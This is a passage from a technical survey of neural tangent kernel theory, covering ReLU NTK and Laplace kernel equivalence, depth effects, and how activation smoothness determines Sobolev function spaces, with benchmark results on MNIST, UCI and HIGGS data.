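Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved the equivalence for two layers with biases. For the network, they added the known eigenvalues of the bias-free kernel, which cover the even degrees, to those of κ0, which cover the odd ones. For the Laplace kernel, they started from its Fourier transform in the surrounding flat space, which falls like ω^(−(d+2)) at high frequency ω. The eigenvalue at degree l is an integral of ω times this transform times a squared Bessel function of order l + (d−1)/2. The Bessel function is tiny until ω reaches about l, and beyond that its square averages to about 1/ω. The integral is then roughly

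∫ ω · ω^(−(d+2)) · ω^(−1) dω, from l to infinity,

which is proportional to l^(−(d+1)). The actual proof replaces this estimate with upper and lower bounds.

For deeper networks, Geifman and colleagues proved that adding a layer never removes functions from the space. Each new layer multiplies the tangent kernel Θ^(L) by Σ̇^(L+1) and adds another kernel. The RKHS of a product of two kernels contains the products of functions from the two kernels' spaces. The space of Σ̇^(L+1) contains the constant function 1, so the product's space contains every function in the space of Θ^(L). Adding another kernel keeps all of these functions in the space.

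This left open whether deep networks have a strictly larger function space, though numerical evidence suggested that they do not. For a six-layer network, the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel decayed like l^(−1.94) on the circle and l^(−2.75) on S², and those of the Laplace kernel decayed at the same rates. The predicted exponents are −2 and −3, so the measurements supported the match between the two kernels more strongly than the exact power law.

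Chen and Xu proved the missing direction, that the Laplace kernel's space contains the network's, using power series in u. Both kernels have expansions Σ b_n u^n with nonnegative coefficients. If some multiple of the Laplace kernel's coefficients exceeds the network's at every n, the difference is a valid kernel and the inclusion follows. To compare the coefficients, Chen and Xu extended both kernels to complex u. The behaviour of b_n for large n depends on the singularities closest to zero, which lie at ±1 for the network and at 1 for the Laplace kernel. A term (1 − u)^a gives coefficients of order n^(−a−1), so the square roots in both kernels give n^(−3/2). Together with Geifman and colleagues' result, this inclusion proves that the two spaces contain the same functions at every depth.

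This comparison does not depend on the sphere's dimension, so the same constant works for every d. Bietti and Bach's independent proof uses the eigenvalues directly and needs no separate argument for each inclusion. It also gives the constants in front of the power law, and it applies to other kernels once their endpoint expansions are known. But it relies on Chen and Xu's complex-analytic result to justify differentiating the expansions.

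### Why depth leaves the space unchanged

Depth enters through repeated application of κ1. Substituting the expansion of κ1 into itself gives

κ1(κ1(1 − t)) = 1 − t + 2 × (2c/3) t^(3/2) + ….

The exponent stays 3/2 under composition because κ1 has slope 1 at u = 1. The inner function leaves t unchanged to leading order, and each application of κ1 adds the same t^(3/2) term. With L weight layers, the coefficient of t^(3/2) is therefore L − 1 times as large as for one application of κ1.

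The tangent kernel's recursion also contains κ0 applied to the previous layer's kernel. Since that kernel is 1 − t to leading order, the result is still 1 − c t^(1/2). If Θ^(L)(1 − t) = L − A_L c t^(1/2) + …, the recursion gives

A_(L+1) = A_L + L.

With A_1 = 0, the solution is A_L = L(L − 1)/2. The exponent ½ does not change with depth, so for every fixed L ≥ 3 the space is H^((d+1)/2), even without biases. A step activation would give a different result, because κ0 has infinite slope at u = 1 and every further layer halves the exponent.

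A third layer adds the missing odd powers of u even if the network has no biases. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the second hidden layer receives inputs with a positive average, which acts somewhat like a bias. The power series of the outer function includes the square of κ1, and multiplying the u/2 and u²/(2π) terms of κ1 gives a u³ term. Higher odd powers appear in the same way.

With few layers, the odd eigenvalues are still smaller than the neighbouring even ones. Combining Chen and Xu's expansions at u = −1 with the endpoint theorem gives a high-degree odd-to-even ratio of about 0.71 for three layers and 0.90 for four. The ratio approaches 1 as depth increases, because the coefficient at u = 1 grows like L² while the coefficient at u = −1 stays bounded.

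Depth also makes the kernel more sharply peaked. Dividing the kernel by L gives identical inputs a similarity of 1 and makes the coefficient of t^(1/2) equal to −(L − 1)c/2. A Laplace kernel with bandwidth h = 2π/(L − 1) has the same coefficient, so the two kernels' high-degree eigenvalues agree apart from the small parity difference. This bandwidth is about 3.1 for three layers and 0.7 for ten. When Geifman and colleagues fitted Laplace kernels to tangent kernels of different depths, they also found that deeper networks required narrower bandwidths.

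Depth therefore changes how strongly the kernel penalises each frequency, but only by factors that stay bounded as l grows. In the kernel regime, a target outside the two-layer space is also outside the space of a hundred-layer network, provided the two-layer network has biases. Bietti and Bach took this as evidence that the kernel description does not capture the main benefits of depth, since some functions are known to be much easier to approximate with deep networks than shallow ones.

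### Infinite depth

The equality of spaces holds for each fixed depth, but the constants relating their norms get worse without limit as depth increases. Let t_j be the gap that remains between 1 and the similarity of two distinct inputs after j applications of κ1. Once this gap is small, the expansion of κ1 gives

t_(j+1) ≈ t_j − (2c/3) t_j^(3/2),

which leads to t_j ≈ 9π²/(2j²) for large j. At this similarity, κ0 is about 1 − c√t_j = 1 − 3/j. For a very deep network the tangent kernel's recursion becomes

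Θ^(L+1) ≈ (1 − 3/L) Θ^(L) + 1.

Trying a solution of the form qL gives q = 1 − 3q, so q = ¼. As the depth of a ReLU network without biases goes to infinity, its kernel divided by L therefore approaches 1 for identical inputs and ¼ for any two different inputs. The convergence is slow, and at u = 0.5 the ratio is still about 0.41 for six layers.

For n distinct training inputs, the limiting kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and ¼ everywhere else. Ridgeless regression then predicts

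n/(n + 3) × the average training label

at every new input, however close it is to a training example. The network fits its training data and learns nothing else except the average. Training also loses its preference for low frequencies, because every pattern of labels with average zero has the same eigenvalue, ¾.

This limit takes the width to infinity first and the depth afterwards. At ordinary depths the kernel is far from it.

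### Bietti and Bach's tests

Bietti and Bach compared kernels of different depths on two sets of 28-by-28-pixel images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They used ridge regression with a target of 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the others. They split each set's 60,000 training images into 50,000 for fitting and 10,000 for choosing λ, and averaged the test accuracy over five random splits.

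| Kernel | MNIST accuracy (%) | Fashion-MNIST accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NTK, 2 layers | 98.49 | 90.65 |
| NTK, 3 layers | 98.53 | 90.62 |
| NTK, 4 layers | 98.49 | 90.55 |
| NTK, 5 layers | 98.46 | 90.50 |
| NNGP, 2 layers | 98.60 | 90.75 |
| NNGP, 3 layers | 98.67 | 90.87 |
| NNGP, 4 layers | 98.66 | 90.89 |
| NNGP, 5 layers | 98.65 | 90.88 |
| Laplace | 98.39 | 90.38 |

The NTK's accuracy varies with depth by only 0.07 percentage points on MNIST and 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST. This fits the theory but is weak evidence that the function spaces are equal, because the NNGP kernels, which have smoother spaces, differ from the tangent kernels in accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. The Laplace kernel differs from them by about as much. Bietti and Bach suggest that the NNGP kernels do slightly better because the two tasks are relatively smooth. They attribute the slightly lower accuracy at two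 layers to the missing odd degrees, but the tangent kernel did best with two layers on Fashion-MNIST.

Bietti and Bach designed another experiment to show the difference between the kernels more clearly. The inputs were random points on S³, and the target was 1 where w·x ≥ 0.7 and 0 elsewhere, for a fixed direction w. This target has a jump, so it lies outside all the kernels' function spaces. When they allowed very small values of λ, the error fell at a similar rate for all the kernels as the number of examples grew. When they set a higher minimum for λ, the tangent and Laplace kernels did better than the smoother kernels on large samples.

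The shrinkage factor μ_l/(μ_l + λ) explains this result. A kernel has to fit high frequencies to reproduce the jump, and a smooth kernel has small eigenvalues at those frequencies. A smaller λ can compensate for this, but gradient descent then needs more steps to reach the solution. Kernels with different function spaces can therefore have similar accuracy if computation is unlimited.

The last test used a finite number of random neurons and a smooth, even target,

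exp(−(1 − w·x)^(3/2)) + exp(−(1 + w·x)^(3/2)),

which lies in the space of κ1. Bietti and Bach trained only the last layer, with about √n neurons for n examples. One hidden layer gave lower errors than two, although it had fewer weights. At infinite width, the extra layer brings no larger function space, and in this test it made the finite approximation worse.

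## How the activation function sets the smoothness, 2021 to 2026

Adding layers leaves the function space of a ReLU network's tangent kernel unchanged, but replacing ReLU with another activation function can change it. The effect depends on the activation's smoothness s, the order of the lowest derivative that jumps at zero. ReLU has s = 1 because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The activation CELU equals x for x ≥ 0 and α(e^(x/α) − 1) for x < 0. Its slope approaches 1 from both sides of zero, but its second derivative jumps from 1/α to 0, so s = 2.

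For a network with randomly initialised biases and a finite s ≥ 1, the rule on S^d is

NTK space = H^(d/2+s−1/2), as for a Matérn kernel with ν = s − 1/2

NNGP space = H^(d/2+s+1/2), as for a Matérn kernel with ν = s + 1/2.

The eigenvalues decay like l^(−(d+2s−1)) for the NTK and l^(−(d+2s+1)) for the NNGP kernel. Holzmüller and Schölpple proved this for every depth L ≥ 2 and for all activations that are infinitely differentiable on each side of zero, with derivatives that grow no faster than some power of x. The NTK rate also holds if the biases start at zero.

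On S², the ReLU tangent kernel has the function space H^(3/2), and its eigenvalues fall with frequency l like l^(−3). For CELU, the space is H^(5/2) and the eigenvalues fall like l^(−5). Doubling the frequency from 10 to 20 therefore divides the eigenvalue by about 8 for ReLU and about 32 for CELU. H^(5/2) is also the ReLU network's NNGP space, so training every layer of a CELU network gives the same function space as training only the last layer of a ReLU network.

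The tangent kernel is one order rougher than the NNGP kernel because it contains the activation's derivative. Write φ̂(u) for the NNGP kernel of a two-layer network without biases, also known as the dual activation of φ. The tangent kernel of the same network is

Θ(u) = φ̂(u) + u φ̂'(u),

and φ̂' is also the dual activation of φ'. Differentiating φ lowers its smoothness from s to s − 1. The second term is therefore the rougher of the two, and it sets the order of the sum.

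### From powers of ReLU to other activations

Vakili and colleagues proved the rule in 2021 for powers of ReLU, max(0, x)^s, which have smoothness s. They scaled each activation so that its NNGP kernel κ_s equals 1 for identical inputs. Consecutive kernels then satisfy

κ_s'(u) = (s²/(2s−1)) κ_(s−1)(u),

which for s = 1 is the familiar κ1' = κ0. Integrating the expansion of κ1 near u = 1 gives the kernel for squared ReLU:

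κ_2(1 − t) = 1 − (4/3)t + (2/3)t² − (16c/45)t^(5/2) + …, with c = √2/π.

One integration raises the first fractional exponent from 3/2 to 5/2, and each further integration adds one. The eigenvalue decay follows from these exponents by the endpoint theorem. Because the networks had no biases, Vakili and colleagues proved that the network's space is equivalent to a Matérn space only for three or more layers. For two layers, they proved that it lies inside the Matérn space.

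They also warned that for s > 1 the constants in the eigenvalue decay grow exponentially with depth, whereas for ReLU they grow at most like L². The difference comes from the slope of κ_s at u = 1, which is 1 for ReLU and 4/3 for squared ReLU. If two inputs have similarity 1 − t, with t small, each layer of squared ReLU multiplies t by 4/3. The term t^(5/2) therefore grows by a factor of (4/3)^(5/2), or about 2.05, per layer.

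Haas and colleagues later used the condition on the eigenvalues to make the link to Sobolev spaces on the sphere precise. For s ≥ 2, powers of ReLU are smoother at zero than ReLU and also grow faster at infinity, so either property might have produced the smoother kernel. CELU grows only linearly but has the same function space as squared ReLU, so the smoother kernel does not require faster growth.

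### The jump at zero

Holzmüller and Schölpple's proof splits the activation into simple pieces with one jump each and a smooth remainder. The pieces are

q_k(x) = sgn(x) x^k/(2·k!).

Only the k-th derivative of q_k jumps at zero, and it jumps by 1. Let Δ_k be the jump in the k-th derivative of φ at zero. Subtracting Δ_k q_k from φ for every k from s to M − 1 leaves a remainder whose derivatives below order M don't jump. For ReLU, the only jump is Δ_1 = 1, which gives max(0, x) = |x|/2 + x/2, the identity that explained the missing odd frequencies. For CELU with α = 1, every derivative from the second onwards jumps by −1, so the subtracted terms begin −x|x|/4 − |x|³/12.

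The dual activation of q_0 is arcsin(u)/(2π). Its expansion near u = 1, with t = 1 − u, contains the term −t^(1/2)/(√2 π). Integrating k times gives the dual activation of q_k, whose first fractional term is, up to sign, b_k t^(k+1/2). The first three constants are b_0 = 0.225, b_1 = 0.150 and b_2 = 0.060.

Since φ̂ is quadratic in φ, it also contains a cross term for each pair of pieces q_i and q_k. If i and k differ by an odd number, one piece is an even function and the other is odd, so the cross term is zero. If they differ by an even number, all the fractional exponents in the cross term exceed (i + k)/2, which is at least s + 1. So no cross term affects the t^(s+1/2) term.

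The remainder requires an argument about Hermite coefficients. For a function with M derivatives, the n-th coefficient is smaller than n^(−M/2) for large n, while the nonzero coefficients of q_k have size n^(−3/4−k/2). In the power series of φ̂, every term that involves the remainder therefore has a coefficient that falls quickly with n. A large M makes their sum as smooth as necessary, even at u = 1 and u = −1. Near u = 1, this leaves

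φ̂(1 − t) = polynomial + (−1)^(s+1) Δ_s² b_s t^(s+1/2) + smaller terms,

and near u = −1 the fractional term has the same size. The endpoint theorem also requires control over the derivatives of the smaller terms. For ReLU, Bietti and Bach got this from complex analysis. It is not obvious that the terms with a general remainder extend to complex u, so Holzmüller and Schölpple instead repeat the split with a larger M for each derivative they need to bound.

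The kernel of a deep network combines dual activations by addition, multiplication and composition. As with ReLU, composition leaves the fractional exponents unchanged because the inner function is 1 − bt to leading order, with b > 0. At u = 1 the fractional terms from all the layers have the same sign, so they cannot cancel. When the network has biases, the total of these terms is strictly smaller in size at u = −1 than at u = 1, so both even and odd degrees decay at the predicted rate.

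A Sobolev space also requires a positive eigenvalue at every degree, and the endpoint theorem alone allows finitely many zeros. These kernels have none because they are valid on spheres of every dimension, and for such kernels a positive eigenvalue at one degree implies positive eigenvalues at all lower degrees of the same parity.

The activation function's behavior at zero alone determines the function space's order of smoothness, even though a neuron's input is almost never exactly zero. The proof restricts the activation function's growth at infinity only to keep the expectations finite.

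The size of the jump affects only the constants, but these can matter a lot in practice. LeakyReLU replaces the zero half of ReLU with a line of slope ε. With ε = 0.99, the slope jumps by 0.01, so Δ_1² is 0.0001. The function space is the same as for ReLU, but the eigenvalues at high frequencies are about 10,000 times smaller.

ELU, which equals α(e^x − 1) for negative x, is similar. It has s = 2 for α = 1 and s = 1 for every other α. By a rough estimate, for two layers on S² with α = 1.01, the eigenvalues decay at the smoother rate l^(−5) up to frequencies above 100, and then at l^(−3). The function spaces for α = 1 and α = 1.01 would therefore look the same on a dataset too small to resolve those frequencies.

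### Common activations

The table gives the result for networks with randomly initialised biases. SELU is a scaled ELU whose slope jumps from about 1.76 to 1.05, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Activation | x < 0 | x ≥ 0 | s | NTK space | NNGP space | NTK eigenvalues on S² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 1 | 0 | undefined | H^(d/2+2^(1−L)) | undefined |
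| ReLU | 0 | x | 1 | H^(d/2+1/2) | H^(d/2+3/2) | l^(−3) |
| LeakyReLU, ε ≠ 1 | εx | x | 1 | H^(d/2+1/2) | H^(d/2+3/2) | l^(−3) |
| SELU | λα(e^x − 1) | λx | 1 | H^(d/2+1/2) | H^(d/2+3/2) | l^(−3) |
| ELU, α ≠ 1 | α(e^x − 1) | x | 1 | H^(d/2+1/2) | H^(d/2+3/2) | l^(−3) |
| CELU, and ELU with α = 1 | α(e^(x/α) − 1) | x | 2 | H^(d/2+3/2) | H^(d/2+5/2) | l^(−5) |
| Squared ReLU | 0 | x² | 2 | H^(d/2+3/2) | H^(d/2+5/2) | l^(−5) |
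| tanh | tanh x | tanh x | ∞ | inside every H^r | inside every H^r | faster than any power |
| GELU | xΦ(x) | xΦ(x) | ∞ | inside every H^r | inside every H^r | faster than any power |
| SiLU | x/(1+e^(−x)) | x/(1+e^(−x)) | ∞ | inside every H^r | inside every H^r | faster than any power |
| Polynomial of degree m | polynomial | polynomial | ∞ | polynomials up to degree m^(L−1) | polynomials up to degree m^(L−1) | zero above degree m^(L−1) |

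Holzmüller and Schölpple also computed eigenvalues on S² numerically and found the predicted rates. They suggest CELU as a convenient activation for theory because it is smooth enough for some gradient flow proofs that don't work for ReLU, and its function space is still a known Sobolev space.

The theorem does not cover activations with a kink away from zero, such as a ReLU clipped at 6. Holzmüller and Schölpple expect similar results for these, but the proof would need new reference functions in place of the q_k. They also conjecture that if different layers use different activations, the least smooth one determines the function space.

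### Steps, smooth functions and polynomials

A step activation has no tangent kernel. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent would never move the inner weights. The formula for Θ fails too, because the slope of κ0 is 1/(π√(1 − u²)), which is infinite for identical inputs.

The NNGP kernel does exist, but it becomes rougher with depth, unlike the kernels with s ≥ 1. Near u = 1 the dual activation of a step behaves like 1 − t^(1/2), up to a constant. Each further layer takes the square root of the difference from 1, giving t^(1/4) and then t^(1/8). On S² the function space is H^(3/2) for two weight layers, H^(5/4) for three and H^(9/8) for four. The order approaches 1 as depth grows, and H^r on S² is an RKHS only for r > 1.

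Infinitely smooth activations have no jump, so their kernels have no fractional term at either endpoint. The error function erf is an example with simple formulas. Combining the two kernel formulas that Lee and colleagues give for it, the two-layer tangent kernel without biases on the sphere is

Θ(u) = (2/π) arcsin(2u/3) + 4u/(π√(9 − 4u²)).

Its singularities are at u = ±3/2, outside the range of possible cosines, whereas those of the ReLU kernel are at u = ±1. The coefficients of the power series therefore shrink geometrically, eventually by a factor of about 4/9 from one odd power to the next.

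With biases, all the eigenvalues of such a kernel are positive, although they fall faster than any power of l. The RKHS therefore contains every polynomial and lies inside every Sobolev space. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the sphere arbitrarily closely, so the kernel is universal. However, approximating a rough target closely requires functions with very large RKHS norms.

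Networks with a polynomial activation lack this universality. With one hidden layer, an activation of degree m produces polynomials of degree at most m, and each further hidden layer multiplies the maximum degree by m. A network with activation x² + x and two hidden layers therefore computes polynomials of degree at most 4. On S² these form a 25-dimensional space, so no such network can fit arbitrary labels on more than 25 inputs, however wide it is. Depth enlarges the function space for polynomial activations, but not for activations with finite s ≥ 1.

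### Networks without biases

A two-layer network without biases splits into an even part and an odd part that do not interact. Any activation φ is the sum of an even function, (φ(x) + φ(−x))/2, and an odd function, (φ(x) − φ(−x))/2. The even function produces all the even frequencies and the odd function produces all the odd ones, so smoothness can differ between the two sets of frequencies.

The piece q_k is even when k is odd and odd when k is even, so a jump in the first or third derivative affects even frequencies, and a jump in the second affects odd ones. CELU first jumps in the second derivative and next in the third, so its odd part has s = 2 and its even part has s = 3. SELU jumps in the first and second derivatives, so its even part has s = 1 and its odd part has s = 2. This table shows the tangent kernels on S².

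| Activation, two layers, no biases | Even frequencies | Odd frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, LeakyReLU | H^(3/2), l^(−3) | linear functions only |
| SELU, ELU with α ≠ 1 | H^(3/2), l^(−3) | H^(5/2), l^(−5) |
| CELU | H^(7/2), l^(−7) | H^(5/2), l^(−5) |
| Squared ReLU | degrees 0 and 2 only | H^(5/2), l^(−5) |
| tanh | none | inside every H^r |
| GELU, SiLU | inside every H^r | linear functions only |

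GELU and SiLU each equal x/2 plus an even function, so their kernels, like ReLU's, lack all odd frequencies from 3 upwards. In their table, Holzmüller and Schölpple list the odd part of SiLU as infinitely smooth but don't note that it is linear.

A third layer restores the general rule for most activations, but not for even or odd ones. If φ is odd, as tanh is, negating the input of a bias-free network negates the output of every layer, so the network can compute only odd functions, whatever its depth.

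A polynomial activation that is neither even nor odd can still give a kernel with missing powers. For the activation x⁴ + x with three weight layers, the kernel is a polynomial of degree 16 in u. Its highest odd power comes from multiplying three factors of u⁴ by one factor of u, which gives 13. Degree 15 is therefore missing, although degrees 14 and 16 are present.

Biases that start at zero repair the tangent kernel, since training changes them, but they have no effect on the NNGP kernel.

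### The smoothness of the initial function

A random draw from a Gaussian process is rougher than the functions in the RKHS of its covariance kernel, and the eigenvalues show by how much. At initialisation, the coefficient of each harmonic of degree l is normal with variance μ_l. There are about l^(d−1) such harmonics, so the expected squared H^r norm of an infinitely wide network's initial function behaves like

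Σ l^(d−1) · l^(2r) · l^(−(d+2s+1)) = Σ l^(2r−2s−2).

The sum is finite exactly when r < s + 1/2. The initial function is therefore d/2 orders less smooth than the NNGP space, and its smoothness does not depend on the dimension. Holzmüller and Schölpple prove that a randomly drawn initial function has this smoothness with probability one when s + 1/2 > d/2. For ReLU, this condition holds on the circle and S².

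The ReLU tangent kernel's space is H^1 on the circle and H^(3/2) on S². In both cases the initial function belongs to H^r exactly when r < 3/2, so it lies inside the kernel's space on the circle and just outside it on S². *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) extends the ReLU result to higher dimensions using power spaces, which replace each eigenvalue μ_l by μ_l^p. The initial function lies in the power space only for p < 3/(d+1). The tangent kernel's own space has p = 1, so the initial function is far outside it when d = 9, where the limit is 0.3.

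The roughness of the initial function f_0 matters because training in effect fits g − f_0, where g is the target. For d ≥ 2, if g lies in the ReLU tangent kernel's function space, then g − f_0 lies outside it, however smooth g is. Using a paired initialisation or subtracting f_0 from the network's output avoids this problem.

Holzmüller and Schölpple compare the infinite-width limit with that of a random walk. A walk with n small steps has n jumps, while its limit, Brownian motion, is continuous and typically changes by about √δ over a short time δ. Similarly, the slope of a finite ReLU network on the circle jumps at the network's kinks, while at infinite width the slope is continuous and changes by about √δ over a distance δ. They conjecture that a finite random network belongs to H^s but to no smoother Sobolev space, which would make the limit half an order smoother.

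The triangle wave is a counterexample for ReLU, since it belongs to H^r for every r < 3/2, the same range as for the infinitely wide network. The infinitely wide network is smoother as measured by how much the slope can change between two nearby points, but its Sobolev order, which depends on averages over all inputs, is no higher.

### Choosing an activation for a kernel

The relation between activations and kernels also works in reverse. Daniely and colleagues' square-root construction gives an activation for any chosen NNGP kernel. Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2021), in *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*, did the same for the tangent kernel. Adding uφ̂'(u) to φ̂(u) multiplies the k-th term of its power series by k + 1. To obtain the kernel Σ a_k u^k as the NTK of a two-layer network without biases, one therefore chooses, with the normalised Hermite polynomials h_k,

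φ(z) = Σ ± √(a_k/(k+1)) h_k(z).

The signs are arbitrary, so many different activations have exactly the same kernel.

The Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 is e^(u−1) on the sphere, with a_k = 1/(e·k!). An activation with Hermite coefficients 1/√(e·(k+1)!) has this kernel as its NTK. The first four of these Hermite coefficients are 0.607, 0.429, 0.248 and 0.124.

The NTK can also be computed from a formula for the NNGP kernel, without knowing the activation. *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (2022) shows how to get the kernel of the activation's derivative from the NNGP kernel, even for inputs of different lengths. For example, if the NNGP kernel is e^(u−1), the derivative's kernel is also e^(u−1), and the two-layer NTK is (1 + u)e^(u−1).

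In the construction of Simon and colleagues, one hidden layer can produce every rotation-invariant kernel that is valid on spheres of all dimensions. Networks with more nonlinear hidden layers can produce only some of these kernels. For example, they cannot produce u³ + u, because the degree of any polynomial kernel they produce is a product of two or more whole numbers greater than 1, and 3 is prime. This restriction holds even if each layer has its own activation.

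To test the construction, Simon and colleagues chose seven target kernels, three of them from deep networks. They approximated each with a degree-5 polynomial and built the corresponding activation function. In networks with 2^18 (about 262,000) hidden neurons, the empirical tangent kernels were very close to the targets.

However, kernels with nearly equal values can have different function spaces. A network with one hidden layer and a degree-5 polynomial activation can only compute polynomials of degree at most 5. On S² these form a 36-dimensional space, so the network cannot fit arbitrary labels on 37 inputs, whereas the deep ReLU kernel that its kernel approximates can do so for any number of inputs. The difference comes from the ReLU kernel's small coefficients at high powers, which are barely visible in a plot.

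Haas and colleagues used the opposite effect, changing a kernel's predictions without changing its function space. They added a small, rapid sine wave to ReLU. By Simon and colleagues' formulas for sine and cosine activations, the wave ε sin(az + π/4) on its own has the tangent kernel

(ε²/2)(1 + a²u) e^(−a²(1−u)).

With height ε = 0.01 and frequency a = 100, this is a peak of height about 0.5 and width about 0.01 around identical inputs. The tangent kernel of plain ReLU, without the factor √2, equals 1 for such inputs. A wave that is barely visible in the activation adds a substantial spike to the kernel because its derivative is 100 times larger than the wave itself. The sine is infinitely smooth, so ReLU's kink still determines the order of smoothness, and the space remains H^((d+1)/2). Haas and colleagues designed the spike so that a network could fit noisy labels without distorting its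 predictions elsewhere.

### Depth and infinitely smooth activations

For finite s ≥ 1, networks with biases have equivalent spaces at every depth from two layers upwards. For polynomial activations of degree at least 2, each added layer enlarges the space. For other infinitely smooth activations, Holzmüller and Schölpple's theorem shows only that the space contains every polynomial and lies inside every Sobolev space. Many different spaces satisfy both conditions, so the theorem does not determine whether depth changes the space. According to Holzmüller and Schölpple, more precise results exist only for two-layer networks, including work by Murray and colleagues on tanh and Gaussian-shaped activations.

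Depth does matter for at least one such activation, φ(z) = sin z + cos z. Its two-layer NNGP kernel without biases is e^(u−1), and a third layer turns this into exp(e^(u−1) − 1). Expanding both kernels in powers of u, the coefficient of u^n is larger in the three-layer kernel by a factor of

Σ_j e^(−j) j^n/j!, summed over j = 0, 1, 2, ….

The factor is about 2,200 at n = 10 and grows without limit. The eigenvalue at degree l is a sum, with positive weights, of the coefficients of u^l, u^(l+2) and so on, so the ratio of the eigenvalues also grows without limit. The third layer therefore makes the function space strictly larger.

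The same is true of the tangent kernels. Training both layers multiplies the two-layer coefficients by only n + 1, which is not enough to match those of the three-layer kernel. The open problems that Holzmüller and Schölpple list include precisely describing the spaces for infinitely smooth activations in general, among them the spaces of deep tanh, GELU and SiLU networks.

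## Inputs off the sphere and other architectures, 2020 to 2026

The function spaces described so far belong to fully connected networks with inputs of unit length. In practice, people usually rescale each input coordinate separately to mean 0 and variance 1, which leaves inputs of many different lengths. Their networks often also contain convolutions, skip connections and normalisation layers. For ReLU networks, the order of smoothness is the same for general inputs, but only if the biases start at random values. Adding skip connections doesn't change the order either. Convolutions change which functions are easy to learn, in a way that a single order of smoothness cannot describe.

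### Inputs of different lengths

Multiplying the input of a ReLU neuron without a bias by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In a whole network without biases, doubling the input therefore doubles the output. Geifman and colleagues, in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved that the tangent kernel has the matching form

k(x, x') = ‖x‖ ‖x'‖ Θ(u),

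where u is the cosine of the angle between the inputs and Θ is the kernel on the unit sphere. The functions in its RKHS are

f(x) = ‖x‖ · g(x/‖x‖),

with g in the kernel's space on the sphere. Each of them is zero at the origin and linear along every ray that starts there.

The Laplace kernel depends only on the difference x − x', so its functions do not have this form. Suppose the only training example is (x_1, y_1) and the new input is 2x_1. Ridgeless regression with the tangent kernel predicts 2y_1, while the Laplace kernel predicts y_1 exp(−‖x_1‖/h), which is about 0.37y_1 if the bandwidth h equals ‖x_1‖. The tangent kernel also cannot fit the same nonzero label at both x_1 and 2x_1.

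Biases initialized at zero add a term to the neural tangent kernel that depends only on the angle between the inputs. The kernel's function space then contains functions of the form ‖x‖g_1(x/‖x‖) + g_2(x/‖x‖). In a two-layer network, only the biases supply the odd frequencies from 3 upwards, so these components are constant along each ray from the origin, while the even components from frequency 2 upwards grow linearly with ‖x‖. A function that is constant along rays but varies with direction is discontinuous at the origin.

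### NTK and Laplace kernels on real data

Geifman and colleagues tested whether these differences affect accuracy on 90 classification datasets from the UCI repository, each with fewer than 5,000 examples. They also gave the Laplace kernel the same dependence on length as the bias-free tangent kernel:

‖x‖ ‖x'‖ exp(−c√(1 − u)).

They did the same for the Gaussian kernel and for the γ-exponential family, which raises the distance in the Laplace kernel to the power γ. The ranks in the table compare the methods on each dataset, and a lower average rank is better.

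| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| NTK | 81.95 | 28.34 |
| Laplace | 81.12 | 33.28 |
| Homogeneous Laplace | 81.74 | 29.60 |
| Gaussian | 81.03 | 35.76 |
| Homogeneous Gaussian | 81.46 | 32.66 |
| Homogeneous γ-exponential | 82.25 | 26.26 |
| Finite neural network | 81.02 | 38.06 |

Making the Laplace kernel homogeneous raises its accuracy by 0.62 points and closes most of the gap to the NTK. Replacing the Laplace kernel with the much smoother Gaussian kernel lowers accuracy by only 0.09 points in the ordinary version and 0.28 in the homogeneous one. On these datasets, the kernel's dependence on input length affected accuracy more than its order of smoothness did, though all the differences are small.

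The kernels also performed similarly on larger datasets. HIGGS has 11 million training examples of simulated particle collisions. Models were scored on the probability that they ranked a random positive example above a random negative one. The NTK scored 82.09 per cent, the homogeneous Laplace kernel 82.00 and the homogeneous Gaussian kernel 81.97. A deep network from earlier work had scored 88.5. On MillionSongs, a regression task with 460,000 training examples, the NTK had a mean squared error of 79.97 and the homogeneous Laplace kernel 79.79.

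Lencevičius compared the kernels on the original inputs and after rescaling each input to unit length. The tests included synthetic functions with two to ten inputs and data on concrete strength and forest fire area. The NTK, Laplace and Gaussian kernels all seemed to fit a curve with two input coordinates better from the original inputs than from inputs rescaled onto the unit circle.

Projection can also make a problem impossible to learn. Lencevičius trained on 500 noisy values of the Ackley function, a standard test surface with many small dips, using coordinates between 1 and 7. After projection, the two-layer NTK predicted about 12.67 everywhere, with a variation of 10^(−8). Lencevičius traced the flat fit to the kernel's scale parameter, which had shrunk almost to zero, but setting the parameters by hand gave similar results. Lost information probably contributed, since projection turns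 all the points on a ray into the same input.

### From the sphere to a ball

Random biases make it possible to carry the spherical theory over to inputs in R^p, the space of lists of p numbers. As in the construction of Basri and colleagues, the bias becomes a weight on an added constant coordinate, here x̃ = (x, 1). If the weights and biases start with the same normal distribution, the network's first layer acts on x̃ exactly as a bias-free layer would. The map

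φ(x) = x̃/‖x̃‖, with ‖x̃‖ = √(1 + ‖x‖²),

sends R^p to the upper half of the sphere S^p. Up to a constant factor, the tangent kernel is

k(x, x') = ‖x̃‖ ‖x̃'‖ K(φ(x)·φ(x')),

plus a constant for the output bias, where K is a bias-free kernel on S^p.

The inputs now cover only part of the sphere, so spherical harmonics are no longer the kernel's eigenfunctions. Lai and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by working directly with the formula for a two-layer network on an interval, and found that the kernel's i-th largest eigenvalue falls like i^(−2). *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates*, by Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), extended the result to higher dimensions and to networks with three or more weight layers. They proved that, for a wide class of decay rates, restricting a rotation-invariant kernel to part of the sphere does not change how fast its eigenvalues decay.

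If the eigenvalues on the sphere follow a power law, those on a patch decay with the same exponent. The eigenvalues on the patch cannot exceed those on the whole sphere. If N rotated copies of the patch cover the sphere, a function on the sphere can be split into N pieces, one per copy. The kernel is rotation-invariant, so it has the same eigenvalues on each copy, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then shows that the i-th eigenvalue on the patch is at least 1/N times the (Ni)-th eigenvalue on the sphere. For a power law, these factors of N change the constant but not the exponent.

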